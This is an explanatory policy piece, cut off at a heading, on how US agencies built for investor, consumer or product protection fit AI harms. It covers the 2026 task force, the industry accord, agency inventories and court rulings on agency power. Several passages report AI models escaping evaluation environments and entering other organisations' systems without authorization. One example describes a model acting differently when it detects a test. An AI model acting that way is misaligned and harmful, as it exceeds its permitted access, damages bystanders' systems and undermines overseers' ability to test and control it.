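# When AI harms fall to regulators built for other purposes

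## What mission mismatch is and why AI produces it

Mission mismatch arises when a government leaves a harm to an agency whose mandate, priorities, powers or expertise were built for a different harm. Artificial intelligence (AI) often produces it in the United States because the agencies that now deal with AI companies mostly got their powers decades before those companies existed. Those powers were meant to protect investors, shoppers, honest competitors or the users of machines.

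The federal government's task force on AI is a convenient example. On 4 October 2026, President Donald Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force and named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as its chair. "Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI, and *AI by any other name* (Dickey) notes that the order introducing the name leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. Clayton is a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the stock and bond markets. *Trump launches Super Intelligence Force with Jay Clayton as AI czar* (Riley, 2026) lists three vice chairs, who are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The vice president and the secretaries of defense and the Treasury also serve.

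Of the offices these four people now hold, only Ferguson's regulates private companies on behalf of the general public, and Congress wrote the FTC's founding statute in 1914. Riley also reports that the task force's recommendations will concern how agencies can respond better under powers they already hold. If agencies must address AI harms with existing powers, it matters a good deal what Congress meant those powers to do. The members' own offices may matter less, because the task force only gives advice and does not license or fine anyone, and Trump may have picked them for reasons unconnected with their agencies' statutes.

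### What a mandate fixes

A mandate is the job a statute gives an agency. Congress uses it to set the agency's goal, its powers, the firms it regulates, and the trigger, meaning the event that activates a legal duty or power. The FTC's goal, for example, is fair dealing in commerce. Its trigger is an unfair method of competition or an unfair or deceptive practice. The agency can investigate companies, sue them and obtain orders to stop such conduct. It regulates most businesses, but not banks or airlines, which Congress left to other agencies.

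An agency needs all of these to act. If the trigger has not occurred, or the statute does not cover that kind of company, the agency cannot use its powers, however bad the harm is. If it tries, the company can take it to court.

Mandates also shape agencies more slowly, through hiring and budgets. An agency that Congress judges on its fraud cases hires fraud lawyers, and over decades they come to fill its staff. A mismatch can therefore outlast a change in the law, because an amendment can assign the agency a new subject immediately without giving it people who understand that subject.

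### Three families of regulator

Most of the agencies that come up in arguments about AI belong to one of three families.

Market integrity regulators protect investors. The main American one is the SEC, which supervises the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees brokers. These regulators act when someone sells a security, misleads the people who trade in it, or fails to file the reports public companies owe their shareholders. They succeed when investors have accurate information and trading is orderly. A listed company that accurately describes a danger to its shareholders has largely met its duties under securities law, even if the danger remains.

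Competition and consumer protection regulators protect buyers and the competition between sellers that is supposed to keep prices down. The FTC does both jobs and shares competition enforcement with the Justice Department. Companies have to notify these agencies of large mergers and wait before completing them, but the agencies deal with nearly everything else after a cartel or a deceptive sales practice has already cost somebody money. They measure success by lower prices, wider choice and refunds. These goals can conflict with safety. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed in September 2026 that AI developers slow down together so that new models get a proper evaluation, but competition lawyers are trained to distrust agreements among rivals to release products later.

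Product safety regulators protect the people who use a product and, for products such as cars, the people nearby. They judge success by reductions in deaths and injuries. When they act varies more than it does in the other two families. The Food and Drug Administration must approve a new drug before anyone can sell it, whereas the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which covers household goods, mostly waits for a defect to appear and then seeks a recall. Of the three families, this one has the goal closest to what people worried about AI want. But its statutes cover particular kinds of product, such as drugs, cars or toys, and a model that runs in a data centre and answers questions about all three fits awkwardly into those categories.

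### Four kinds of mismatch

An agency can be wrong for a harm in four different ways. Here they are with an invented example of each:

1. The law does not reach the harm. A company tells its investors the truth about a model, the model then helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers, and the securities regulator finds no false statement to punish.
2. The agency gives the harm low priority. A consumer agency has good legal grounds for a case against an AI developer but spends the year on subscription scams, which bring in more complaints and quicker refunds.
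3. The agency lacks the knowledge. Engineers who test cribs and batteries receive a report that a model behaves differently when it detects a test, and nobody on the staff can check whether this is true.
4. The agency's powers act at the wrong time. An agency that can order recalls learns of a dangerous model while the developer is still training it, when there is nothing to recall.

The type of mismatch matters because more money may fix an agency's lack of knowledge, but it won't make a statute cover a harm that falls outside it. Mismatch also varies in degree. The most extreme form is a regulatory gap, in which no agency has both the authority and the practical means to address a harm. In much milder cases, a badly matched agency may still do some good.

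The government's handling of two Anthropic models in June 2026 illustrates mission mismatch. Fortune (2026) reported that officials effectively took Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by subjecting them to export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before making them available. Export controls exist to keep sensitive technology from people abroad who would misuse it. But the worry about Mythos was its skill at hacking, according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank that describes this use of export controls as unprecedented. That skill would be just as dangerous if a thief in the United States used it.

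So a law with another purpose stopped distribution, which an agency limited to fines and refunds could not have done. But a rule about who may receive a technology abroad does not specify how secure a model must be before people at home can use it. Presumably the officials and the company had to work that out between themselves.

### Why general-purpose models produce all four

Most products fail in a few typical ways, and lawmakers can guess in advance which agency should watch for them. But the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list all the uses its customers will find, let alone all the harms. The Super Intelligence Force faced this problem at its first official meeting, on 15 October. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the force commissioned a study from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure;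 biosecurity and "dual-use" applications (those with both peaceful and harmful uses); and model control and accountability.

One model can raise all of these at once. If the government divides them among the agencies with the nearest mandates, each agency gets a piece that is small beside its main job and therefore likely to get low priority. Each also needs its own staff who can test a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), and such people are scarce and expensive to hire. Model control, roughly whether a developer can keep its model from doing things nobody asked for, doesn't obviously belong to any of the three families.

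AI can also cause third-party harm, meaning harm to people who are neither customers of nor investors in the company that caused it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic has disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and got into other organisations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI have disclosed testing incidents in which their models also reached beyond the test environment. The owner of an affected system may be a third party in this sense. Securities law offers such a person very little, and consumer law was mostly written to protect customers.

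The same incidents happened during testing and did not require a sale. A statute triggered by a sale, a false advertisement or a defect in a finished product does not apply at that stage. The problem extends beyond formal tests to what the industry calls internal deployment, in which a company's own staff use an unreleased model. In an August article on the government's plans for reviewing new models, Fortune (2026) noted that internal deployment has been cited as a blind spot. An agency that waits for products to reach the public also will not know what an unreleased model can do unless the company tells it.

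There is still a decent case for leaving AI to existing agencies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi that he favours regulating sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. A medical regulator is likely to know more about a missed diagnosis than a general AI agency would, and when a hospital or bank puts a model to a familiar use, its regulator is well placed to see the damage. That seems right for such uses, but the approach works less well when a harm starts in the developer's laboratory, before the model has entered any sector, or when it affects a bystander in whichever sector the model happened to reach.

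### The US position in December 2026

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, and the White House's national AI policy framework (2026) is only a proposal. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days. The law firm Skadden stresses in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) that the arrangement is voluntary. Officials finished the detailed framework for reviewing the models in August and reportedly declined to publish it. The Commerce Department manages the reviews, and *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have gone through them.

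The other main instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed on 29 September 2026. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* that on the same day the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The accord sets out four commitments, originally without dates. The companies agreed dates with the task force on 3 December.

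| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment | Roadmap by 31 December 2026; minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls are working and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Formed by 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
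| An independent committee of the board that oversees all of this and receives the reports | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The accord fits the problem better than the older statutes do in that it covers harm to third parties, starting in training. Its controls apply to training as well as release and extend to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and the companies undertake to stop their models from hacking or entering other people's systems in unintended ways. But nobody has legal authority to enforce it. Mascellino writes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump described it to reporters as morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

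Much of the content is also still undefined. The December dates are deadlines for each company to hire its auditor, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, points out that no deadline is set for the auditor to finish. The White House calls the minimum standards "internal," as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so auditors at Meta and OpenAI could end up checking against quite different lists. The companies promised only to "aim" for a January meeting of their board committees. All the reports in the four commitments go to the board, and none go to an agency. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight, and the published dates do little to address this objection. Kupor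 and other officials believe securities law will supply the missing pressure.

According to Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, the task force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and determine what the federal government is responsible for. That period began when the group adopted its charter on 15 October, so the report is due around 12 February 2027. The charter calls for plans to respond to AI-enabled threats while "preventing overregulation and regulatory capture" (an industry's hold over its own regulator). The group has also told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is unclear what consequences a company would face for not reporting, since Congress did not create the task force and gave it no penalties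 to impose.

Its members disagree about how much oversight they want. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has worked behind the scenes to encourage some, while Michael and the former AI czar David Sacks worry that new rules would slow development or reduce competition. Kupor objects to legislation on the grounds that a fixed set of rules would soon be obsolete. He has suggested that the group may end up dividing AI regulation among federal agencies, while others have proposed a new regulator. Without new legislation, each agency would then have to handle its share under its existing mandate.

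## Step one: list the agencies that could act on a given harm

Before the task force can divide AI harms among existing agencies, someone has to work out which agencies have a legal basis for acting on each one. The federal government tried something similar in 2019, when Trump ordered agencies to review their powers over AI, and in 2020 the White House budget office told them to list the relevant statutes. Only the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) seems to have answered in detail, according to *Taking Further Agency Action on AI*, by Dobbs-Allsopp, Shaw and colleagues.

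Even a full set of answers could have left gaps, because agencies know the matters they already handle and have little reason to list a harm that no agency covers. It is safer to start with the harm and then look for agencies that could act on it.

### The procedure

1. Describe the harm by its victim, its cause, the company responsible and the moment it occurs.
2. Look for statutory hooks under each of those headings. A statutory hook is the phrase in an existing law that an agency relies on to claim authority over a new matter, such as the ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" that the FTC enforces.
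3. Mark where different agencies' hooks overlap and where there are none.

The description needs all four headings because Congress builds different statutes around different ones. Securities law focuses on a victim, the investor, and banking law focuses on a type of company. Merger review focuses on a period, the weeks before a deal closes. The rules on dangerous pathogens focus on a cause, so someone who searched only by victim would miss them.

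The first list should include agencies even when their authority is uncertain. In its 2024 memo *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, the Institute for Law and AI (LawAI) deliberately included powers that the government was unlikely to use or would probably have to defend in court. A power that fits one heading is only a possible basis for action, and the next step considers whether a court would let the agency rely on it.

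Suppose an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) escapes a test environment and breaks into a small firm's servers. The victim is a third party and the harm happens before any sale, so consumer law offers little help. The cause is unauthorised access to a computer, which the Justice Department can prosecute under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, though the Act is aimed at people who meant to break in. No federal agency licenses AI developers as such, so there is almost nothing to list under the company heading.

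Someone other than the developer may be responsible. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026) note in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people.

The table applies the procedure to this harm and four others. It leaves out the new state laws on frontier AI.

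| Harm | Victim | Cause | Company responsible | Moment | Overlaps and blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI agent breaks into a stranger's network | A bystander. The SEC requires a listed victim to tell investors about a serious breach | Unauthorised access: Justice Department | Developer, tester or customer. The FTC can act if the company misled its customers about security | Testing or use | Some overlap after the break-in; no hook before it |
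| A model helps someone make a biological weapon | The public. HHS has public health powers, mostly for use once an outbreak begins | A pathogen: HHS, Agriculture and Justice Departments | Laboratories holding listed pathogens must register; model developers need not | Release or export of the model: Commerce Department | Heavy overlap on the pathogen; little on the model |
| A chatbot harms a minor | A child who uses the product: FTC, which also enforces children's privacy law | Conversation. The Food and Drug Administration may act if the company markets the chatbot as a treatment | Most consumer businesses: FTC and state attorneys general | After release | Federal and state overlap; no hook for testing before release |
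| A car crashes under automated driving | Occupants and people nearby: National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | A vehicle defect: NHTSA | Carmaker or taxi operator: NHTSA and state licensing offices | On the road. The National Transportation Safety Board can investigate but cannot regulate | Federal and state overlap; no federal approval before sale |
| A developer uses a dangerous model only internally | Perhaps nobody yet | The model's capabilities: no hook | The SEC can act if the developer misleads investors | Before any sale. Export rules may apply if foreign staff see a controlled model | Almost entirely blank |

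The biological weapon row lists many agencies, but the count is misleading because their powers apply to the pathogen or to the person handling it. LawAI looked for ways to extend those powers to the AI model. The Justice Department could sue to block a model's release by arguing that the developer was knowingly assisting the development of a weapon, but there was no precedent for such a suit. HHS could in theory read its duty to keep listed pathogens away from terrorists as covering AI models, but LawAI expected courts to reject a licensing scheme based on that duty alone.

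Of the harms in the table, crashes have the best coverage. States license drivers and NHTSA regulates vehicles, but these roles overlap when the driver is software built into the vehicle.

For the internal model, the only legal basis for action tied to the model itself comes from a quirk of export law. LawAI explains that "export" can include showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the United States. Whether the law applied to an unreleased model could then depend on the engineers' citizenship, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is.

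### What the 2024 inventory found

LawAI asked whether existing powers could support a system for tracking and licensing advanced chips and the training and release of frontier models. Its short answer was no, but it also ranked eleven sources of authority, starting with the most useful.

| Authority | How it might reach a frontier developer | LawAI's estimate in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Compulsory reports; possibly control over who gets chips | In use; further use reasonably likely |
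| Export controls | Licences to send chips, software or unpublished models abroad | In use; new uses likely |
| Emergency powers | Conditions on dealings with foreigners; seizure of some devices | The first in use, the second unlikely |
| Federal funding conditions | Safety terms in government contracts and grants | Reasonably likely |
| FTC consumer protection law | Cases over unfair or deceptive conduct; compulsory industry studies | Unlikely for licensing, somewhat likely for tracking |
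| Foreign investment review | Blocking foreign stakes in AI companies | Unlikely to be used directly |
| Atomic Energy Act | Permits for models able to produce nuclear weapons data | Somewhat unlikely |
| Copyright law | Court orders against training on copyrighted works | Unlikely to be used directly |
| Antitrust law | Leniency towards safety agreements between rivals | Unlikely to be used directly |
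| Biological and chemical weapons statutes | Lawsuits to stop a model's release | Unlikely |
| Federal Select Agent Program | Security measures around listed pathogens | Unlikely |

The first entry has changed most. In 2023 President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act to make developers report on their training runs, security and safety test results. Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, and the June 2026 arrangement for early access to models is voluntary. The Defense Production Act was due to expire in September 2025, so anyone relying on it would first need to check what Congress has renewed. Biden's order also used emergency powers to make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. Revoking the order removed that instruction but left the emergency statute in place.

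LawAI thought new uses of export controls were likely but noted that officials had mostly applied them to hardware. The June 2026 action against Mythos 5 and Fable 5 applied them to models. The FTC has also used its power to compel information for industry studies. In September 2025, it ordered several companies to answer questions about their companion chatbots. This is closer to tracking, which LawAI thought somewhat likely, than to licensing.

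The strongest candidates in 2024 were national security powers. The ranking does not include the SEC or the product safety agencies, so two of the three families of regulator are missing from it. This is partly because LawAI was looking for ways to track and license models, and those agencies mostly do other things.

Dobbs-Allsopp and colleagues made a complementary inventory in the same year. They covered the White House and labour, education, housing and financial agencies, and made more than 80 recommendations, mainly about how other organisations use AI rather than how developers build it. Neither inventory estimated the chances of winning in court. Both predate the Supreme Court's June 2024 decision to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so some of the legal powers they list are probably weaker now than they looked then.

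### Where federal documents on AI are thin

A table made by one person can have a blank because that person missed a document. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) works at a larger scale, using 684 federal documents about AI, some enacted and some only proposed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. An earlier project had used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to score how fully each document covered 14 sectors and 24 kinds of risk, with 1 for no mention, 2 for a brief mention and 3 for a clear description of governance measures. Separately, 272 experts had rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5 in a three-round survey in late 2025.

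To compare the two, the researchers rescaled each vulnerability rating *v* to run from 0 to 1, using (*v* − 1)/4. They then found the share of documents mentioning a given risk that also mention the sector, and subtracted it from the rescaled rating. A sector with a rating of 5 and a share of 20% would get 1 − 0.2 = 0.8, a large mismatch. Each sector's overall score is the root mean square of its 24 results, which gives extra weight to large ones. A second version of the score also accounts for depth, the proportion of mentions that scored a 3, so that frequent but shallow mentions count for less.

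Finance has the largest mismatch on both versions. Its median rating was 5, "extremely vulnerable", for 17 of the 24 risks, yet only 93 of the 684 documents mention it. Health care is close behind when depth of coverage is counted. National security appears in 415 documents and public administration in 392, and about two thirds of those documents describe specific measures.

The results by risk matter more for the harms in the table. Security weaknesses in AI systems come up in 332 documents, but only 22% of those go into detail. An official would find little federal guidance on a runaway agent, since 38 documents mention AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones and nine mention the risks of AI systems interacting with each other.

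The finance result is easier to misread. The collection mostly excludes general laws that do not mention AI, but finance has many such laws, and they are the ones this step is meant to list. The study therefore shows that federal bodies have written little about AI in finance, not that nobody regulates it. It also gives a failed bill the same weight as a major executive order, and the earlier project compared the model's coding with human experts' on only six documents before using the model on the rest. Hung and colleagues treat the scores as a relative ranking and not as a measure of any gap's size, which seems right.

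### What borrowed duties bring with them

Schwab and colleagues studied the same problem outside the United States and China. They read laws, guidance, strategies and bills from twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union (EU), as of 30 July 2026. They coded 382 provisions on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting, only 22% of which are in binding law. Of the 144 public bodies named in the texts, 31 were created for AI, and nearly four in five existed before they took on AI work.

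Only five of the 101 documents in this study come from financial regulators, but four of them supply 15 of the 55 provisions that the researchers class as enforceable soft law, meaning recommendations from a body that has enforcement powers. Schwab and colleagues explain that a financial supervisor writes to firms it already licenses and inspects. A bank that ignores a supervisor's letter about AI can expect questions at the next inspection, whereas a software company runs little risk by ignoring a ministry's ethics guidelines.

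That explanation is plausible, but part of the result comes from how the researchers coded the provisions. They counted a "should" as enforceable whenever the body behind it had enforcement powers, and financial supervisors nearly always have them. The study also records what documents require, not what firms do. Experts who knew local practice gave the explanation some support. One expert reviewer said the central bank's guidance in the United Arab Emirates works as hard law because a bank that disregards it risks its licence.

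Reporting duties written for other purposes usually keep their original triggers when they are applied to AI. A financial firm may have to report a data breach, a service outage or a suspicious transaction. If an AI failure causes none of these, the firm may not have to report it, however serious it is. South Korea's general AI law sets duties for developers but creates no channel for reporting serious incidents. The only duty to report them that Schwab and colleagues found in South Korea was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies.

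An agency can sometimes adapt the trigger. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when a suspicion arises from the use of generative AI or deepfakes, so an existing reporting duty now covers a new kind of event. But the duty still applies only to firms that already had to report. Of the 97 provisions in single-sector documents, four call for evaluating the general-purpose model itself, and none of the four is enforceable. A table like the one above should therefore list the trigger beside each hook. Otherwise, a reporting duty for banks can seem to cover a harm that starts in a developer's lab.

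### Whether overlap helps

Several rows of the table list more than one agency, and scholars disagree about whether that helps. The legal scholar William Buzbee argues that it can leave a problem unattended, a situation he calls a regulatory commons. When a harm is spread out and authority over it is divided, each regulator has little reason to act. The public is unlikely to blame any one of them for the status quo. A regulator that does step in will find it hard to claim credit, and it cannot control the others, whose actions may undermine its work. Each agency can therefore sensibly leave the matter to someone else, even if the result is bad for everyone.

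The political scientist Martin Landau argued the opposite in 1969. He began with an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought government should have backups too. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes the arithmetic behind this, which Landau took from the mathematician John von Neumann. Each added backup cuts the chance of total failure by a multiple. If each of three agencies misses a harm 30% of the time, and they fail independently, all three miss it only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

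The benefit of having several agencies depends on their independence, and on each trying as hard as it would alone. If a developer uses a model only internally, three agencies might all rely on the developer's account of what the model can do. If that account is wrong, all three miss the danger, and the second and third add almost nothing.

*A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) points out that earlier work took the agencies' behaviour as given. In its model, agencies choose how hard to work and may want different things from the politicians who assign the task. Suppose that each agency in the example works less hard because it knows about the other two, and so misses the harm 70% of the time. The chance that all three miss it is then 34%, which is worse than with one diligent agency.

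Agencies can also look like backups for each other when a response actually depends on all of them. Schwab and colleagues found eleven jurisdictions with a body that evaluates AI models, but only the EU's AI Office could act on what it found. Elsewhere, one body has to spot the danger and another has to respond. If each independently does its part 70% of the time, both succeed only 49% of the time. Landau's argument supports having two agencies that can each do the whole job, but it doesn't support splitting the job between them.

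Researchers would need records of what agencies do to tell the two theories apart. They could look at harms that several agencies have authority over and find cases where the first agency declined to act. Landau's theory predicts that another would often step in, whereas Buzbee's predicts referrals, silence and long delays. The best evidence would come from Congress giving a second agency authority over a harm, because researchers could then see whether the first agency spent less staff time on it and opened fewer cases. They would also need to allow for formal coordination agreements, since an agency that steps back under an agreed division of labour is not shirking.

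The 2020 inventory slightly supports Buzbee's argument, because the White House asked many agencies the same question and almost none answered. But the request came in the last months of Trump's first term, and the change of administration may explain the lack of answers just as well.

Researchers would need to choose carefully which harms to compare. A case about a chatbot that hurts a child is attractive to any regulator, so several may rush to bring it whatever the law says about overlapping jurisdiction. Break-ins by AI agents would be a better test, because the victims are scattered and no agency is the obvious one to blame.

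## Step two: check whether the statute reaches the harm

A company can challenge an agency's order in federal court by arguing that Congress never gave the agency the power to issue it. Agencies relying on some of the provisions that look promising in the step-one table would probably lose.

### How judges read an old statute

Judges begin with the statute's words, which are often very broad in old regulatory laws. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces a law that defines "drug" to include any article, other than food, "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". Read alone, that phrase might cover a mattress. Judges also look at the structure of the statute, especially whether the duties that come with a classification such as "drug" make sense for the new thing. They look at the agency's history, including whether it has used the power this way before or has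 told Congress that it lacks that power. They also consider the agency's expertise, on the theory that Congress would not give a decision to officials who know little about the subject.

For forty years agencies had an advantage in these disputes because *Chevron*, a 1984 decision, required judges to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that rule in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, a case about a fisheries regulation. The justices held that an unclear statute still has a best reading and that judges must find it themselves, including when the dispute is over the limits of the agency's own power.

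Judges may still find an agency's view persuasive. Traditionally they gave the most weight to interpretations that officials adopted soon after Congress passed the law and kept ever since, which puts an agency at a disadvantage if it newly claims power over AI under a statute from 1914 or 1950. Agencies do better when the legal question depends on technical facts that their staff understand. Some statutes also explicitly leave a matter to an official's discretion, and then judges mainly check that the official stayed within the limits of that discretion and gave sensible reasons. The end of *Chevron* deference matters most in the lower courts, because the Supreme Court had not deferred to an agency under *Chevron* since 2016.

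Courts apply a tougher rule, the major questions doctrine, to an agency's largest claims of authority. *The Major Questions Doctrine*, a summary by the Congressional Research Service (Congress's research staff), describes two steps. Judges first ask whether the agency is claiming authority over an issue of "vast economic and political significance". If it is, they ask whether Congress clearly gave it that authority. A plausible reading of a vague phrase is not enough. No court has set a figure for "vast", and *West Virginia v. EPA*, an essay from the libertarian Cato Institute named after the case discussed below, finds that the Supreme Court has given lower courts little guidance.

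### Tobacco and the drug regulator

In 1996 the FDA tried to regulate cigarettes as devices for delivering a drug, nicotine. It had good evidence that people smoke largely for nicotine's effects on the brain and that manufacturers designed cigarettes to produce those effects. Because 82% of adult smokers had their first cigarette before they were 18, the FDA proposed to stop sales to people under that age and restrict the advertising that reached them, but not to ban cigarettes.

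The tobacco industry sued, and in 2000 the Supreme Court ruled against the FDA by five votes to four in *FDA v. Brown & Williamson*. The majority's main argument began with the statute, which lets the FDA leave a drug or device on the market only if it is safe for its intended use. The agency had just documented that tobacco was killing more than 400,000 Americans a year, so if cigarettes were devices, it would have to ban them. But Congress had passed six laws since 1965 on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale with warnings. LSU Law's *Reading a case closely* reproduces the opinion with notes for students.

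The FDA had anticipated this problem. It argued that keeping cigarettes on sale was safer because a sudden ban would leave millions of people in withdrawal and create a black market. The majority replied that the statute required officials to weigh a product's benefits to its users against its risks to them, not to compare one public health policy with another. The agency's past position also weakened its case, because since 1914 the FDA and its predecessor had told Congress that they had no authority over tobacco unless the seller made health claims.

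The mismatch here was that the FDA would have had too much power rather than too little, and no legal way to use only part of it. Congress fixed this nine years later with the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act of 2009, as Tobacco Control Laws' *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson* notes. Under that Act the FDA decides what is "appropriate for the protection of the public health", which is roughly the comparison it had tried to make in 1996, and it may not ban cigarettes altogether. Congress also told the agency to reissue most of its 1996 rules, and they took effect in 2010.

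Winning in court might not have settled the matter. In 1975 a district court held that the Consumer Product Safety Commission had authority over cigarettes under a law on hazardous substances. Congress removed the commission's authority over tobacco the next year, before the commission could use it.

### A workplace agency and a general health risk

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets workplace safety standards. In November 2021 it ordered employers with at least 100 staff to have their workers vaccinated against COVID-19 or tested every week. The government expected the order to cover 84 million people. In January 2022 the Supreme Court blocked it, six to three, in *NFIB v. OSHA*.

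According to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Supreme Court Report*, the majority found that Congress had told OSHA to set workplace safety standards but not broad public health measures. SCOTUSblog explains that the majority did not see COVID-19 as a risk that comes with having a job, because people catch it almost anywhere else they gather as well as at work. OSHA had also never imposed anything similar in its half-century history.

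The dissenting justices pointed out that OSHA regulates fire and sanitation, even though fires also break out at home. *The OSHA Mandate Decision and the Sixth Circuit*, from the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog, recounts the majority's answer that nobody can undo a vaccination at the end of the working day. That answer concerns how intrusive the remedy is and does not really address the comparison. The blog also reads the opinion as leaving OSHA free to regulate COVID-19 dangers that are greater at work. A rule for laboratories that handle the virus would presumably qualify.

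Some AI harms resemble COVID-19 in this respect. If a model helped someone shut down a power grid, investors, employees and shoppers would suffer along with everybody else. The regulator responsible for one of these groups could truthfully tell a court that that group was in danger, but it might still lose because the danger has no particular connection with investing, working or shopping.

### Power plants and the national energy mix

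The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) seemed to have clearer authority when it acted on carbon dioxide from power plants, since controlling air pollution is its main job. Section 111(d) of the Clean Air Act let it set limits for existing plants based on the "best system of emission reduction." For decades, the systems it chose were equipment or practices that made a plant run more cleanly. In the Clean Power Plan of 2015, the agency also counted shifting electricity generation from coal to gas and renewables as a "system." It projected that coal could supply 27% of the country's electricity by 2030, down from 38% in 2014. The limits were so strict that no existing coal plant could meet them without cutting its output or paying for cleaner generation elsewhere.

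The plan never took effect. The Supreme Court suspended it in 2016, and in *West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2022) six justices held that Congress had not authorised it. They accepted that generation shifting is a "system" in the dictionary sense, but said that almost anything is. They also reasoned that the EPA had found a transformative power in a little-used provision that Congress had designed to fill gaps, and that Congress had repeatedly declined to pass a carbon trading scheme of the kind the plan amounted to. Finally, they cited a budget request in which the EPA had written that understanding trends across the electricity system required expertise it had not traditionally needed.

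An agency whose goal is to prevent a harm still needs authority over the means it chooses. Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, argued that cutting power plant pollution is exactly what the EPA is for. The majority answered that nobody would expect the Department of Homeland Security to make trade policy, even if doing so would reduce illegal immigration. Likewise, a product safety agency could not decide how much computing power a developer may use just because it wants to prevent injuries from AI.

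### What the rulings of 2025 and 2026 add

Old statutes sometimes cover new technology easily. In *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld, by seven votes to two, a rule applying the Gun Control Act of 1968 to kits for assembling untraceable guns at home. The Act covers weapons that people can readily convert into working guns, and the majority found that at least some kits plainly qualify. The Act's requirements for serial numbers and background checks also make as much sense for a kit as for a finished pistol, so officials did not face the FDA's problem with cigarettes.

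The tariff case went the other way. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president respond to foreign threats by, among other things, regulating imports. Trump relied on it to impose tariffs on most of the world, and the government collected more than $200 billion. In February 2026, six Supreme Court justices held in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the power to "regulate" does not include the power to tax. They observed that the SEC can regulate securities trading but cannot tax it. When Congress delegates tariff powers, it mentions duties explicitly and usually caps them. No earlier president had used the Act to impose a tariff in its half century.

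The six justices in the majority disagreed about the reasoning. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the major questions doctrine, but only Justices Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett joined him on that. The other three, led by Kagan, reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation. The law professor Ronald Levin argues in *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that the doctrine now looks more tenuous. He notes that Barrett described her version as ordinary interpretation, and that nobody in the majority suggested the doctrine had changed the outcome.

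This may be too hopeful for a domestic regulator. The three dissenters would have upheld the tariffs, and one of them, Justice Brett Kavanaugh, argued that the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs. But all three had joined the *West Virginia* opinion. With Roberts and Gorsuch, they make five justices who have backed the doctrine against a domestic agency, even without Barrett. Del Terzo (2026), in *Article I and the Major Questions Doctrine After Learning Resources*, considers the doctrine's future far from settled.

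The part of the ruling most relevant to AI is Roberts's statement that the doctrine has no exception for emergency statutes, partly because emergency powers tempt presidents to find emergencies. Only three justices signed that passage, so it does not bind lower courts. Still, national security and emergency laws were the strongest legal bases in LawAI's 2024 ranking, and people who favor using them can no longer assume that judges will read them broadly. The 1977 Act still allows a president to investigate, block or prohibit certain dealings with foreigners, so identity checks on foreign cloud customers look much safer legally than a charge on foreign users of American models.

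### What agencies do when a harm nearly fits

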